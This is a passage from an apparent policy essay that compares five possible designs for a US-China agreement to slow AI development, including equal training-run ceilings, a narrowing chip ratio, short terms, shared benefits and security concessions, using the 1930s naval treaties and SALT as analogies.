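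American politics is moving away from any such trade. Talking Points Memo's *Why Republicans Joining Dems in Pledges to Go After Chip Export Controls* (2026) describes many Republicans as ready to support a bill for tighter controls. EconoTimes' *Johnson Backs U.S. Curbs on Chip Sales to China Amid AI Rivalry* (2026) reported in November that House Speaker Mike Johnson also backs restrictions. Smuggling has added to the pressure for tighter controls. *The China syndrome threatens America’s AI lead even with chip controls* (2026) puts the value of restricted Nvidia chips now in Chinese hands at $10 billion.

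### Five designs

An agreement could offer China something other than freer chip sales, or combine several concessions. The table compares five possible designs.

| Design | What the United States gives up | Why China might stay | Likely objection in Washington |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal ceiling on training runs | Its lead in the size of training runs | The same rule for both, with room to grow | China catches up in the best models |
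| Ratio that narrows on a schedule | Part of its relative lead in chips each year | Better terms each year it complies | Later governments bear most of the loss |
| Short fixed term with review | Some progress during the term | It has not accepted second place for good | China uses the time to build chip factories |
| Shared access to benefits | Some computing capacity | It would lose the benefits by leaving | The United States is paying a rival |
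| Security concessions | A quick return to full-speed research | It has less to fear from an American breakout | The United States has less insurance against cheating |

**Equal ceilings** come closest to the equality that the commerce ministry asked for. Scher and colleagues' draft sets such ceilings and would also make the two countries equal founding members of the council that ran the agreement, though the United States would keep its larger stock of chips. In 1934 Japan demanded a common upper limit, even though its ambassador said privately that it would never build up to that limit. This suggests that formal equality can matter a good deal to a laggard even when it does not expect to use it.

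The SALT I agreement of 1972 shows that a leader can resent unequal numbers too. It capped American and Soviet missile launchers at 1,710 and 2,358 for five years, so the American limit was about 73 per cent of the Soviet one. The Americans gave up little in practice, because the agreement did not count bombers, in which they were ahead, and many of their missiles carried several warheads. Senator Henry Jackson objected anyway, and Congress passed his amendment asking the President not to accept lower levels than the Soviet Union's in any later treaty.

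The two governments agreed in 1974 on a ceiling of 2,400 missiles and bombers for each side. They wrote equal limits into the SALT II treaty of 1979, but the Soviet Union then invaded Afghanistan and the Senate never approved the treaty. Equal limits met Jackson's complaint but did not guarantee ratification. Some Chinese strategists draw a bleaker lesson from the period. In Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China*, an American visitor to Beijing recalls that when he mentioned US-Soviet nuclear cooperation, his counterpart replied that it "did not end well for the Soviet Union".

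Every design in the table would pass Jackson's test, because none would put the United States behind. But many American leaders now want more than equality. In a clip that opens Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI race?*, Scott Bessent says that China is trailing substantially and the United States wants to keep its lead. Negotiators could more easily defend an equal ceiling on training runs in Washington by stressing that it left the American advantage in chips untouched, but this would make the agreement look less equal in Beijing.

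**A narrowing ratio** would give China a reason to wait. Suppose the American stock of chips stays at nine units while China's limit grows by about 18 per cent a year, from one unit to 5.4 over ten years, reaching Japan's 60 per cent. The last column assumes that each country uses half a unit for research and the rest to run models.

| Year | United States | China's limit | Ratio of chips | Ratio of capacity for running models |
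|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 1 | 9 to 1 | 17 to 1 |
| 5 | 9 | 2.3 | 3.9 to 1 | 4.7 to 1 |
| 10 | 9 | 5.4 | 1.7 to 1 | 1.7 to 1 |

Under the London treaty's Reed-Matsudaira compromise, Japan's share of heavy cruisers was highest at the start and could only fall, so Japan had little to gain by staying. Under a narrowing ratio, China would instead have most to lose by leaving early, and the United States would have more reason to leave as the years passed. If China's limit grew by 18 per cent a year, it would rise by only 0.18 units in the first year but by 0.84 in the last. Equal annual steps of 0.44 units would spread the American loss more evenly and avoid the large late shifts that Powell warns about in his analysis of commitment problems. Each step could also depend on a successful inspection, so that the United States got better information in return for a smaller lead.

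China would also need access to enough chips to fill its allowance. If export controls stayed in force and its own factories could not supply the chips, narrowing the agreed ratio would not narrow the actual gap.

**A short fixed term** would mean China did not have to accept second place indefinitely. The prospect of a new conference helped Japanese supporters of the 1930 treaty defend it. A term of about two years would also fit Scher and colleagues' estimate of how soon an outsider might catch up if the United States and China paused but did not enforce the limits elsewhere.

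But a treaty with a known end becomes more tempting to break as the end approaches. Suppose each side gains 0.8 more per period under the treaty than in a race, a cheater gains 2 before the other side detects the cheating one period later, and the discount factor is 0.9. With five periods left, a cheater would lose 0.8 in each of the following four. That loss is worth about 2.5 today, more than the gain. With four periods left, the loss is worth about 1.95, so cheating is worthwhile. If each period is a year, a five-year treaty is safe only in its first year. If inspectors can detect cheating within a month and the other numbers stay the same, only the last few months are at risk.

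Negotiators could reduce the problem by holding the review well before the agreement ends and letting it continue unless someone objected. The prospect of renewal also gives a cheater more to lose. The United States and the Soviet Union said they would keep observing SALT I after it expired in 1977, while they negotiated its successor. U.S. policymakers would find a short term easier to accept than a permanent treaty, but critics could fairly ask how many chip factories China would build in the meantime.

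**Shared benefits** would fit Chinese officials' language about open and inclusive development. The United States could also provide them while giving up fairly little. In Parrack's example, the United States has 8.5 units of capacity for running models and China has half a unit. If the United States made one unit available to Chinese hospitals, universities and businesses, it would give up 12 per cent of its capacity and triple China's. The United States would still have five times as much as China.

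American companies are instead restricting Chinese access to their models. Chhabra told the Senate that Anthropic had barred access from China and, in September 2025, from any company with majority Chinese ownership. China might also distrust a benefit that Washington could switch off. Hajdari reports that in July the State Department told American diplomats to push back against talk of a technology "kill switch", so other countries evidently share that worry. Data centres in a third country might help, if both sides trusted the host. But if China mainly wanted independence, the offer would still make up for only part of what it lost.

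**Security concessions** would address the greatest danger to China from a limit on research compute, which is that the United States could suddenly return to research with nine times as many chips. A data centre that can switch quickly from serving customers to research is the AI counterpart of an American base at Guam. The United States could agree to remove some of the equipment that links chips for large training runs from most of its centres, so that they would be slow to convert. It could also agree to stop new deliveries as soon as either side gave notice.

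If a limit allowed only a quarter of the chips serving customers to switch to research, the American gain from a three-month head start would fall from 9.7 months to about 3.9, by the rough square-root rule. China would accept the same limit but give up less, because it has so few chips to convert. Like the freeze on bases, the limit would be the same for both sides but would mainly restrain the stronger one.

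Limiting the connections between chips would be a greater sacrifice for the United States than Article XIX was. Large models need fast connections even to serve customers, so American companies would lose some performance every day to reassure China about an emergency. They could also take longer to respond if China broke the agreement first, though the United States could tolerate some delay because it would still have far more chips.

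Softer security promises would require smaller concessions. In November 2024 Biden and Xi agreed that a human must control any decision to use nuclear weapons. China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* (2026), a student prize essay, takes this agreement as a starting point for wider cooperation. The two countries could also promise not to attack each other's data centres. Such rules treat both countries alike, but they do not compensate China for accepting fewer chips.

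All five designs need an American government that wants a slowdown enough to make concessions for it. Hughes could offer to scrap half-built battleships because voters disliked the cost of finishing them. Americans have some comparable misgivings about AI. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) quotes an AP-NORC poll from early October in which 64 per cent of Americans thought AI was developing too fast and 8 per cent too slowly. But the question was about speed, and voters who want AI to slow down may still punish a president who lets China catch up. Trump told the United Nations in September that his government would encourage AI, "not rein it in", so for now the leader may be harder to bring into negotiations than the laggard.
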